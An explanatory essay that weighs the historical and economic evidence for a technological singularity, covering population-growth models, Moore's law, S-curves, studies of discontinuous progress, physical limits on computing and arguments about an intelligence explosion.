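Von Foerster's team said little about how a larger population speeds its own growth. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, and each person benefits from all of them. Better technology produces more food, which supports more people, who have more ideas.

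In the simplest version, land is fixed and output is $AP^{\alpha}$, where $A$ is the level of technology, $P$ is population and $\alpha$ is below 1 because extra farmers on the same land add less and less. Population grows until income per person falls to the minimum people need, so $P$ is proportional to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. If technology grows at the rate $gP$, then

$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}P.$$

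The growth rate is proportional to population, so the growth exponent is 2, close to the 2.01 from von Foerster's fit. With $\alpha = 1/2$, for instance, doubling the level of technology quadruples the population, which then invents four times as fast.

Kremer tested this by comparing population with its growth rate from a million years ago to 1990, and found that the two had risen together for most of that time. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The largest region began with the most people, so it should have ended up with the best technology and the densest population. By 1500, shortly after Columbus's first voyage, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the people had died out.

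The second test cleverly avoids relying on the shape of a curve, but it has only a handful of cases, and they differ in more than size. The Old World also had many more large animals that people could tame, and more kinds of grain. The Russian researcher S. V. Tsirel objects to the assumption that everyone is equally likely to invent. He says most inventions came from a few places at particular times, such as ancient Greece, Song-dynasty China and industrial England, while people in huge regions invented very little.

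Kremer offered a version of his model that allows for the slowdown in population growth. In it, people have more surviving children as they escape hunger, but fewer once they are richer. Technology can continue to improve, but the extra output no longer increases the population. The model therefore includes a way for the feedback between population and technology to end, which von Foerster's equation did not.

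### Roodman's curve for world output

Income per person kept rising after population growth slowed, so total output might still follow a hyperbola. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tested this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) using estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

Roodman built randomness into growth itself, whereas earlier fits treated the gap between each estimate and the curve as a separate error. In his model, a plague or a prosperous century changes the level of output, and later growth starts from there. The model therefore produces a range of possible futures from any starting point, and he could check whether each historical figure fell within the range the model predicted from the previous figure.

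In the best fit, the growth rate is proportional to roughly the 0.55 power of output, so it rises by about 46 per cent each time output doubles. Output reaches infinity by 2047 in half the simulated paths.

Roodman did not expect this to happen. He took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, and concluded only that the world economy tends over the long run towards instability rather than steady growth. When he added natural resources that production can use up, the modelled economy could collapse instead of exploding. He also found that the model fits the last two centuries rather poorly. Compared with its predictions, growth was surprisingly fast in the Industrial Revolution and surprisingly slow in recent decades. The model assumes that shocks have no lasting effect on the growth rate, which may be why it doesn't capture changes that persist for generations well.

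Without the random shocks, a hyperbola with this exponent can reach infinity in 2047 only if output is growing by about 6.7 per cent a year in 2020. World output was growing by about 3 per cent a year before the pandemic, and starting the curve from that rate moves the asymptote to about 2080. A forecaster who relies on the twelve-thousand-year trend would therefore put the date more than thirty years earlier than one who relies on the latest growth rate, even if both accept the equation.

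### One curve or several

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that the figures for ancient times are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. He also argued that a few separate periods of steady growth could explain the record as well as a single hyperbola.

The ancient figures are weak. Few countries took a census before modern times, so historians estimate population by multiplying an area by a plausible density. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas Kremer used, estimated the number of early humans partly from the population densities of gorillas and chimpanzees. Figures for ancient output are weaker still, because historians usually multiply the population estimate by an assumed income per person close to the minimum for survival. A model fitted to output before about 1500 is therefore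 fitted mostly to guesses about population.

Guesses about ancient populations also change. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, while modern estimates run from about 170 million to more than 300 million. The next table shows how long the population took to double. Its actual figures combine Our World in Data's *Population growth over time* with the dates when the population passed each later level.

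| Doubling (billions) | Actual time (years) | Time by the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Almost 700 | 385 |
| 0.5 to 1 | About 250 | 191 |
| 1 to 2 | 122 | 95 |
| 2 to 4 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 to 8 | 48 | 23 |

Growth sped up between the Middle Ages and the 1970s, and only very large errors in the ancient figures would change that. But it did not speed up as the formula requires, because the first doubling was much too slow and the last took slightly longer than the one before it.

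Population growth also seems to have been uneven before the Middle Ages, with faster growth in the last few thousand years BCE than in the first thousand years CE. Birchenall calculates that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. That prediction would have been about a thousand years too early, which casts doubt on the claim about Charlemagne. The formula could give an accurate date from early data only if growth had stayed on the same curve throughout.

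The economist Robin Hanson divides the record into separate periods, each with its own steady growth rate. In the same 2008 special report as Nordmann, he put the doubling time at about 250,000 years for hunting, 1,000 years for farming and 15 years for industry. Historians disagree about where one period ends and the next begins. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, decades earlier than usual, but his date rests on the assumption that humanity had to pass six very unlikely steps.

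Hanson's version gives critics of the singularity hypothesis only limited support. It has no vertical asymptote, but it has two enormous trend breaks that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating earlier growth. Growth became about 250 times as fast in the first and 67 times as fast in the second. After another break of similar size, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. Two examples are far too few to tell us whether or when a third break will happen, but they show that centuries of steady growth do not rule one out.

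### AI in place of people

The blogger Scott Alexander used the failure of the 1960 forecast to make an argument about AI. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that more people produced more ideas, which supported more people, and that this loop was heading for a singularity until population growth slowed. Richer societies could still pay for more research, but they could not buy more people to do it. He argues that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. New ideas would increase output, which would pay for more computers to run more AI researchers.

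In the SSC Podcast version (2019), Alexander opens by calling the argument "very speculative" and credits most of the good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

The argument is right that slower population growth ended the earlier trend and that AI might restore it. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and parents' reasons for having children have little to do with research. A company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a free computer. If AI could do everything a researcher does, the slowdown in population growth would matter much less.

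But the loop would work only if AI replaced people at every step that limits research. If one step still needed people, it would become the bottleneck, and growth would again depend on the number of people, which may start falling within a few decades.

The historical data can't settle whether or when AI will thoroughly replace people. Von Foerster's date of 2026 and Roodman's of 2047 are extrapolated from centuries when people were the only inventors. A feedback loop that runs through computers would have its own speed, depending on how quickly companies can build chips and how much harder each new idea is to find. If output did explode in the 2040s, Roodman's date would be right partly by luck.

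### Lists of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used a much longer record, plotting major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The gaps shrink from billions of years between the first events to decades between the telephone and the computer.

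The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. The early part of the chart includes the first mammals, the first primates and the first members of the human family, which are all stages in human ancestry. A similar list for beetles would contain different events and might show no acceleration in the last hundred million years.

The same book charts fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums, and their points fall along roughly the same line. Much of this material came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected such lists for a 2002 paper on the growth of complexity. Modis became one of the chart's main critics. Deciding which events are equally important is subjective, and he and others pointed out that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, which alone can produce the line.

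Suppose exactly one notable event has happened in a village every year for a thousand years, so the pace of change has been constant. A villager then writes a short history that includes only eight events, most of them recent.

| Years ago | Years until the next event listed | Events left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 549 |
| 450 | 240 | 239 |
| 210 | 110 | 109 |
| 100 | 52 | 51 |
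| 48 | 28 | 27 |
| 20 | 11 | 10 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | None yet | None yet |

Each gap is a little over half the age of the event that begins it. On Kurzweil's axes, the seven gaps form an almost perfect straight line, and the village appears to be approaching a singularity. The villager can produce this pattern without deliberately choosing events to fit it. If the chance of remembering an event is inversely proportional to its age, a history will on average include as many events from 500 to 1,000 years ago as from 5 to 10 years ago.

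The way Kurzweil drew the chart adds to the effect. Every event on the list happened before today, so the gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age. An event from ten years ago can't be followed by a gap of a century, however slowly the world is changing. The writer Kevin Kelly noticed a related problem, that the line always points to the date the chart was drawn. Someone who drew it in 1526, and remembered events in the same way, would have found a singularity that year. Read literally, Kurzweil's own line reaches the singularity around 2005, when he published the book, not in 2045.

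Using fifteen lists corrects for one author's odd choices, but not for the bias that all the authors share from writing in the present. Older events have also left fewer traces, so even a very careful historian would miss more of them.

The acceleration may still be real. There are far more people now than in the Stone Age, and we would expect them to invent more. But the chart would look much the same whether change had sped up or not, so it is very weak evidence either way. It is also a poor guide to the future, as Modis's own analysis shows. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones and preferred the S-curve, on which change was already at its fastest and would soon begin to slow.

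A better test would set the rule for what counts as an event before anyone looks at the dates, and apply it equally to every period. The study of US patents came closer to this by using the patent office's codes, and it found that new codes were appearing more slowly.

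## Moore's law, S-curves and the frequency of sudden jumps

Moore's law avoids the main problem with lists of milestones, because anyone can count the transistors on a chip. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 AI chip had 80 billion in 2022. The count doubled about every two years for half a century, and few trends in technology are as steep or as well documented.

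### What has doubled and what has stopped

People have used the name "Moore's law" for several different trends. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components manufacturers could economically fit on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. For about three decades the distinction between the trends hardly mattered, because smaller transistors also made chips faster, cheaper and more efficient, but the trends have since diverged.

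Some of the growth in the number of transistors came from larger chips. The H100 covers 814 square millimetres and the 1971 chip covered 12, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years. The physicist Richard Jones measures density by how closely manufacturers can space a transistor's parts and wires. His *Moore's Law, past and future*, on Soft Machines, reports that density doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002.

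Speed stalled much more abruptly. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together, four transistors fit in the space of one, and each switches twice as fast on a quarter of the power. The chip therefore speeds up without getting hotter. This stopped working around 2005, because engineers could not lower the voltage much further without transistors leaking too much current. With the voltage no longer falling, higher speeds produced more heat than a computer could get rid of. The clock speed of Intel's processors had risen from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip ran at 6.2 gigahertz, compared with the roughly 1,200 it would have reached at the old pace.

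The energy efficiency of computing kept improving after 2000, but more slowly. The number of calculations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, but Koomey (2015), in *Efficiency's brief reprieve*, puts the doubling time after 2000 at 2.7 years for a computer working at full output. Efficiency grows 83-fold in a decade at the earlier pace and 13-fold at the later one.

The cost of a calculation matters most for Kurzweil's argument. By his count, the computing speed a dollar could buy was doubling every year in 2001. But Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found in 2022 that the speed per dollar of graphics chips, which now do most AI computation, had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006.

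| Measure | Earlier doubling time | More recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2.2 years (1994–2002) | At least 15 per cent more in TSMC's latest two-year step |
| Clock speed | 2.4 years (1985–2004) | Up about 60 per cent in 20 years |
| Calculations per joule | 1.6 years (to 2000) | 2.7 years |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 1 year (Kurzweil, 2001) | 2.5 years (graphics chips, 2006–2021) |

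Kurzweil forecast that by 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. A leading graphics card of the time cost $1,599. Per $1,000, it fell short of his figure by a factor of nearly 400 in standard arithmetic and 24 in its lowest-precision arithmetic.

In late 2025 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometre" chips, which are among the most advanced of 2026. The name no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip. TSMC says the new process makes a typical design at least 15 per cent denser than the process it introduced two years earlier did, and at that rate density takes about ten years to double. Nvidia still raised the number of transistors in its main AI processor from 80 billion in 2022 to 208 billion in 2024 and 336 billion in 2026, largely by joining two chips, each almost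 as large as a printing machine can expose at once. Chips are still improving quickly, but shrinking transistors accounts for less of the improvement than it used to.

### A road map for the chip industry

Moore's forecast helped make itself come true. A new generation of chips requires new printing machines, chemicals and design software. These come from different companies and are of little use until all of them are ready. In the early 1990s the American chip industry began publishing a road map of what suppliers would have to deliver and by when, and an international version followed and ran until 2016. A contributor to a fiftieth-anniversary report, quoted in Slashdot's *Fifty Years of Moore's Law*, called the law a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies did their best to keep up with it for fear of falling behind competitors.

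The road map probably explains some of the trend's steadiness. A chip maker had little reason to finish a design before the machines to print it were ready, and a strong reason to spend more if the design was running late. Moore's law lasted because companies kept spending, including on ever more researchers. It could end because they no longer find this worthwhile, even if physics allows further progress.

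It is hard to tell from the data whether technological progress depends on effort or only on time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of records. They compared Moore's law, generalized to mean that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, with Wright's law, under which they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast costs best, but only slightly, because production had also grown exponentially in almost every case.

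Suppose the cost of a product follows Wright's law, falling by 20 per cent whenever total production doubles. If production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20 per cent every two years, which is the same steady exponential decline that Moore's law describes. The two laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. If production began to double every four years, Wright's law would predict a 20 per cent fall every four years, while Moore's law would still predict one every two years.

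The Second World War provides a better test, since governments suddenly ordered huge numbers of weapons. François Lafond and colleagues studied these orders and found that experience and a trend independent of it contributed about equally to the fall in costs. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, however, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) cite earlier work in which performance improved exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, and take this as a sign that the trend does not depend on effort. But patents are a rough measure of effort, because companies can spend much more on research without patenting more.

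### When a new technology takes over

The physicist Theodore Modis, who preferred an S-curve for his own list of milestones, makes the same argument about technology in general. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that every exponential trend in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. When the S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the exponential is already 15 per cent above it, so people should be able to tell them apart. He adds that nothing below a tenth of its final size can seriously affect society, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height can still be eaten by rabbits. By his reasoning, a trend that is already changing society has at most about a tenfold increase left.

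The argument's weak point is its comparison with seedlings. Personal computers were already changing office work in 1993, when Intel's new Pentium processor had 3.1 million transistors. Thirty years later, Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion, about 30,000 times as many. Modis expected the number to grow less than eightfold after about 2012. The M3 Max has 30 times as many transistors as the Intel processor he used as his latest example, although the Apple chip also includes a graphics processor.

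His other forecasts have also been inaccurate. He thought internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of Americans, and that outside the United States and the European Union it would rise to 33 per cent within ten years and then pause. By 2022 more than 90 per cent of Americans and about two-thirds of the world were online. He also used American oil production as a model S-curve. Annual production fell for most of the period from 1970 to 2008, but more than doubled by 2019 because companies had learnt to extract oil from shale.

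Kurzweil replies to this criticism that a new method takes over when an old one runs out, and shale oil is an example. The investor Steve Jurvetson makes a similar case in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). He points out that the engineers behind each computer on Kurzweil's chart were only trying to build the best machine they could with the tools of their day, and didn't know their machines fell on a curve.

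Modis answers that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. He calculates that products should replace one another faster as the larger curve nears its ceiling. If the names of computers change three times as often as they used to, the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted by his calculation. But Kurzweil also expects products to change more often, because he thinks progress is accelerating, so faster replacement is consistent with both views. Modis applied his method to Microsoft's Windows and put Windows XP, the longest-lived version until then, at the midpoint. Later versions should therefore have had shorter lives, but Windows 10 went longer than XP without a successor.

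Modis is right that even a series of technologies must level off eventually. Kurzweil accepts this, but they disagree about when. Two twentieth-century technologies suggest that the timing depends a great deal on what people want.

Telecommunications is a good example of a trend sustained by successive technologies. Engineers moved from telegraph wires to coaxial cable and then to glass fibre, which carries light instead of electric current. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined how much information a line could carry, and how far, from 1840 to 2015. It found no point at which this measure moved more than ten years ahead of its trend, even when fibre replaced copper. People wanted to send more data at every stage, and each new method arrived in time to continue the trend.

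Aircraft speed followed a different pattern. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the US Air Force began plotting technological progress in the early 1950s and extending the curves to decide which aircraft to fund decades ahead. By then, jets had replaced propellers at the highest speeds. AI Impacts found that the speed record rose by 16 miles an hour each year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. In 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71, reached 2,193 miles an hour, and no piloted jet has officially flown faster in the fifty years since. If the record had kept rising by 129 miles an hour a year, it would now be above 8,600.

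Rockets were a successor and go much faster than the SR-71, but they are far too expensive for most journeys. Even supersonic airliners used so much fuel and made so much noise that they never became common, and Concorde retired in 2003. Faster aircraft were physically possible, but hardly anyone was willing to pay for them, so passengers today fly at about the same speed as in 1960.

Demand for faster computers remains strong, but nobody has yet found a better switch than the silicon transistor. When clock speeds stalled, engineers put many processors side by side. This helps only with work that can be split into parts that run at the same time, such as training an AI model. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to come next. Flash memory makers now stack more than 200 layers of cells, but processors are still mostly flat. So far, the move to a new method has been slower and less complete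 than he expected.

### What dozens of technologies have in common

Statistical studies of many technologies are less vulnerable to cherry-picking. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. For every possible past year, they extended the trend of the previous five years and compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

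Exponential trends were common. Costs fell by about 39 per cent a year for transistors, 10 per cent for solar panels and 2 per cent for milk. Farmer and Lafond treat each trend as a random walk, so an unusually bad year raises all later costs instead of being made up the next year. Forecast errors therefore grow with the length of the forecast, and they grew at roughly the rate the model predicted. Some trends broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

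The sample over-represents successful technologies, however. Farmer and Lafond used whatever data they could find, and people seldom keep careful records of technologies that fail. They then left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including corn, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Their result applies to technologies already known to be improving, and it supports steady exponential progress rather than acceleration.

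Digital and chemical technologies have both improved exponentially, but at different rates. Some writers think only digital technologies improve this way. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI, quotes a book that attributes the slow progress of batteries to their being chemical devices. But most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample are chemicals, such as polystyrene and ammonia, and their costs also fell exponentially.

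Singh and colleagues tried to estimate these rates for nearly all technologies. They divided US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 fields and estimated each field's rate of improvement from how central its patents were in the citation network. Semiconductors improved by 43 per cent a year, drugs by 7 per cent and oil drilling by 6.5 per cent. The average was 19 per cent, and more than 80 per cent of fields improved by less than 25 per cent a year.

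These are predictions based on 30 technologies with measured rates, and some may be far off. Singh and colleagues predict that a large field covering the copying and detection of biological molecules improves by 5.6 per cent a year, but in Farmer and Lafond's data the cost of DNA sequencing, a closely related technology, fell by 57 per cent a year. In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and materials, puts most gains in energy, materials and transport at only 1.5 to 3 per cent a year. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel, for example, fell by 1.7 per cent a year between 1950 and 2010, a rate that halves it in about 40 years. Smil's figures are lower than the average because he looks at mature industries, but he and Singh and colleagues agree that chips are a poor guide to other technologies.

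*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) further supports Kurzweil. It covers six measures of how well people could store, send and process information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. Each series tracks the best technology available at the time, so the storage series runs from punched cards to magnetic and optical discs. All six grew faster than exponentially, meaning that their doubling times became shorter.

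That is what we would expect if successive technologies kept a trend accelerating. But a hyperbola fitted the data about as well as two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential fitted almost as well. The dates at which the hyperbolas would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful. The records also end in the early 2000s, before most of the slowdown in chips. Nagy and colleagues mention that the economist William Nordhaus found a major break in computer speed around the Second World War. If he is right, Jurvetson was wrong to say that wars had made no meaningful difference to the trend.

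### How often progress jumps

A trend break can also be a single jump. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in history and measured their size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

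*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump of at least ten years' progress, and 12 had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced these large, robust jumps. The table gives some of the results, including a famous advance that barely departed from the earlier trend.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
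|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Tallest structure ever built | About 10,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in recognizing images | Less than 10 |

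People who expect AI to advance suddenly often cite nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives had improved very slowly for centuries. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima weighed 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, because splitting atomic nuclei releases vastly more energy than rearranging the atoms in a molecule. But the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though their evidence on cost is weak. The damage an air force could do in one night also changed much less at first than the energy released per tonne of bomb. In March 1945, a single night of ordinary firebombing in Tokyo killed roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb.

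The same pattern appears across the study. Eleven of the 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, had a large jump. None of the 6 trends that measured how well a product did its main job had one. Six trends are too few to be conclusive, but the difference makes sense. A builder who cares only about height can beat the record by a wide margin, while a product people use every day has to be good at many things at once.

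The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, also depends on the speed and shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically. A quantity that doubles every two years would have to grow suddenly by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about a million billion, to jump 100 years. At that rate, a thousandfold leap in the number of transistors on a chip would count as only 20 years. The result for AlexNet, a neural network that helped to start the current wave of AI, is based on a very short trend of just two years of earlier competition results.

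Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 per cent, but this is much too high as a base rate for technology in general. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden. In a later account of the method, AI Impacts (2019) calls the cases "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. The researchers regard 32 per cent as a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies, judged that 12 might have had big jumps and guessed that a third of these would survive closer study. That gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, which he thought might still be too high.

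Both figures cover a technology's whole recorded history. For forecasting, a rate is more useful, and the trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years. This suggests about a 1 per cent chance of a jump in any given decade, and probably less for a trend that nobody picked for looking sudden. That low rate is a reason to doubt a confident forecast of a jump in one particular measure. But someone who follows a hundred unrelated measures should not be surprised if one jumps within ten years.

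The study covers lasting changes in growth rates in less detail, although the researchers noticed several. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-powered cars and by 164 miles an hour each year afterwards. Like the aircraft record, it later stalled, and it has stood at 763 miles an hour since 1997.

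### How far chips are from the physical limits

Transistors are still much larger than the few atoms' width that Kurzweil expected by 2019. In today's most advanced chips, the gate that switches the current on and off is more than ten nanometres long, or about 50 silicon atoms in a row. Below about five nanometres, electrons increasingly pass through the barrier that is supposed to stop them, so ordinary transistors cannot get much shorter.

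Energy is the more important limit, since heat ended the rise in clock speeds. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that chips of the current type could become roughly 200 times as efficient. That would take between seven and eight doublings, or about 20 years at the pace Koomey measured after 2000.

A more basic limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

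$$k_BT\ln 2.$$

At room temperature this is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. The H100 uses about $7\times10^{-13}$ joules for each calculation with 16-bit numbers, enough to erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. If each calculation has to erase about 1,000 bits, which is a rough assumption, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum. Closing that gap would take 18 doublings, or nearly 50 years at the same pace. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

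Quantum mechanics also limits how fast any system with a given amount of energy can compute. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about $5\times10^{50}$ operations a second. The H100 performs about $10^{15}$. But a computer would have to convert its entire mass into energy to reach Lloyd's limit, which would make it unusable because it would behave like a nuclear explosion.

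## Whether research gets harder as knowledge grows

Today's chips are far from the limits of physics, but researchers still have to find each improvement, and the next one may take more work than the last. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made this their main argument against Kurzweil in a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They called the difficulty the "complexity brake" and argued that the more scientists learn about something as intricate as the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.

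### The complexity brake

Human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes three ways to get that software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly and doesn't seem to be speeding up, and a copied brain would not run unless scientists knew how its parts behave. They thought AI research would also slow as knowledge grew and further progress became harder.

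AI Impacts replied that nobody could evaluate this without measurements. Someone who knows only that progress is slow and that there is far to go can't tell whether researchers will get there by a particular date.

Kurzweil soon answered in the same magazine. He estimated that the compressed human genome holds about 50 million bytes of design information, less than many computer programs contain, and that roughly half of it is for the brain. He also cited a US government report on software, in which a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so the algorithms' efficiency doubled about once a year.

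The genome argument is weak, because a short design can be very hard to find. The combination to a ten-digit lock takes a few bytes to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try ten billion possibilities. The algorithms are better evidence, but they concern a single problem and show only what researchers achieved, not how much work it took. If the number of researchers grew fast enough, progress could have stayed steady even as each improvement became harder.

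Building AI from scratch has gone better than Allen and Greaves expected. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, says that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and he credits a 2026 system with solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Engineers made this progress without a detailed theory of the brain, so slow progress in brain science is no longer a good reason to expect slow progress in AI. But companies also spent enormous sums to achieve it, so this success doesn't show whether research gets harder as knowledge grows.

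### Dividing progress by effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers used to improve a product by 5 per cent a year and the same rate of improvement now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise isn't counted as more research.

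Moore's law is their best-known case. As Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains, they compared the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms with the density of chips, which rose by a steady 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7 per cent a year, compared with about 5 per cent for crop yields and 3.5 per cent for new drugs. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while growth slowed, which left research productivity 41 times lower.

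The economist Teresa Fort and colleagues dispute the general conclusion. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, describes their study of more than four decades of records from individual firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas from each research dollar as they used to, and that an idea still helps a firm grow about as much. If they are right, the economy-wide slowdown must have some other cause. However, the study uses patents to count ideas, and patents are an imperfect measure. The result for Moore's law avoids this problem because chip density measures the technology itself.

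### Chalmers on machines that design machines

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion at length in 2010. Like Good, he imagined each machine designing a better one, provided that people had built the first by a method that can be extended. His argument that this would continue assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent machines.

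The argument depends heavily on the word "proportionate". If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 73rd generation is over 1,000 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. The premise also doesn't specify how long each generation takes, which Ord showed to be just as important.

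Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He wrote that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad points out that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available, so it can't show that gains stay proportional after dozens of rounds. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And it isn't clear that Turing's advantage in design was small. Thorstad is right on each point, which leaves the proportionality thesis without support but doesn't show that it is false.

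### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could keep accelerating. The first is that the burden of proof lies with those who predict it. Sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so people should think it unlikely until they have very strong evidence, and showing that it is possible isn't enough. A reader commenting on Riley Harris's summary of the paper asked what evidence could convince Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion itself. If several good measurements showed that improvements in AI more than offset the extra work of finding the next ones, a sceptic would have to take them seriously.

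Thorstad's next objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. People soon catch the fish in the shallows, and the rest are deeper and warier. US regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not help for long, because the remaining ideas would still be harder to find.

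A more capable researcher can find improvements that others cannot. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares AI to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height, including some that people had missed. They estimate that in March 2026 AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running the same agent again would not yield another week's worth, because it had already found the improvements it could reach. On this view, an intelligence explosion would require each generation of AI to be capable enough to find the improvements that make the next generation more capable.

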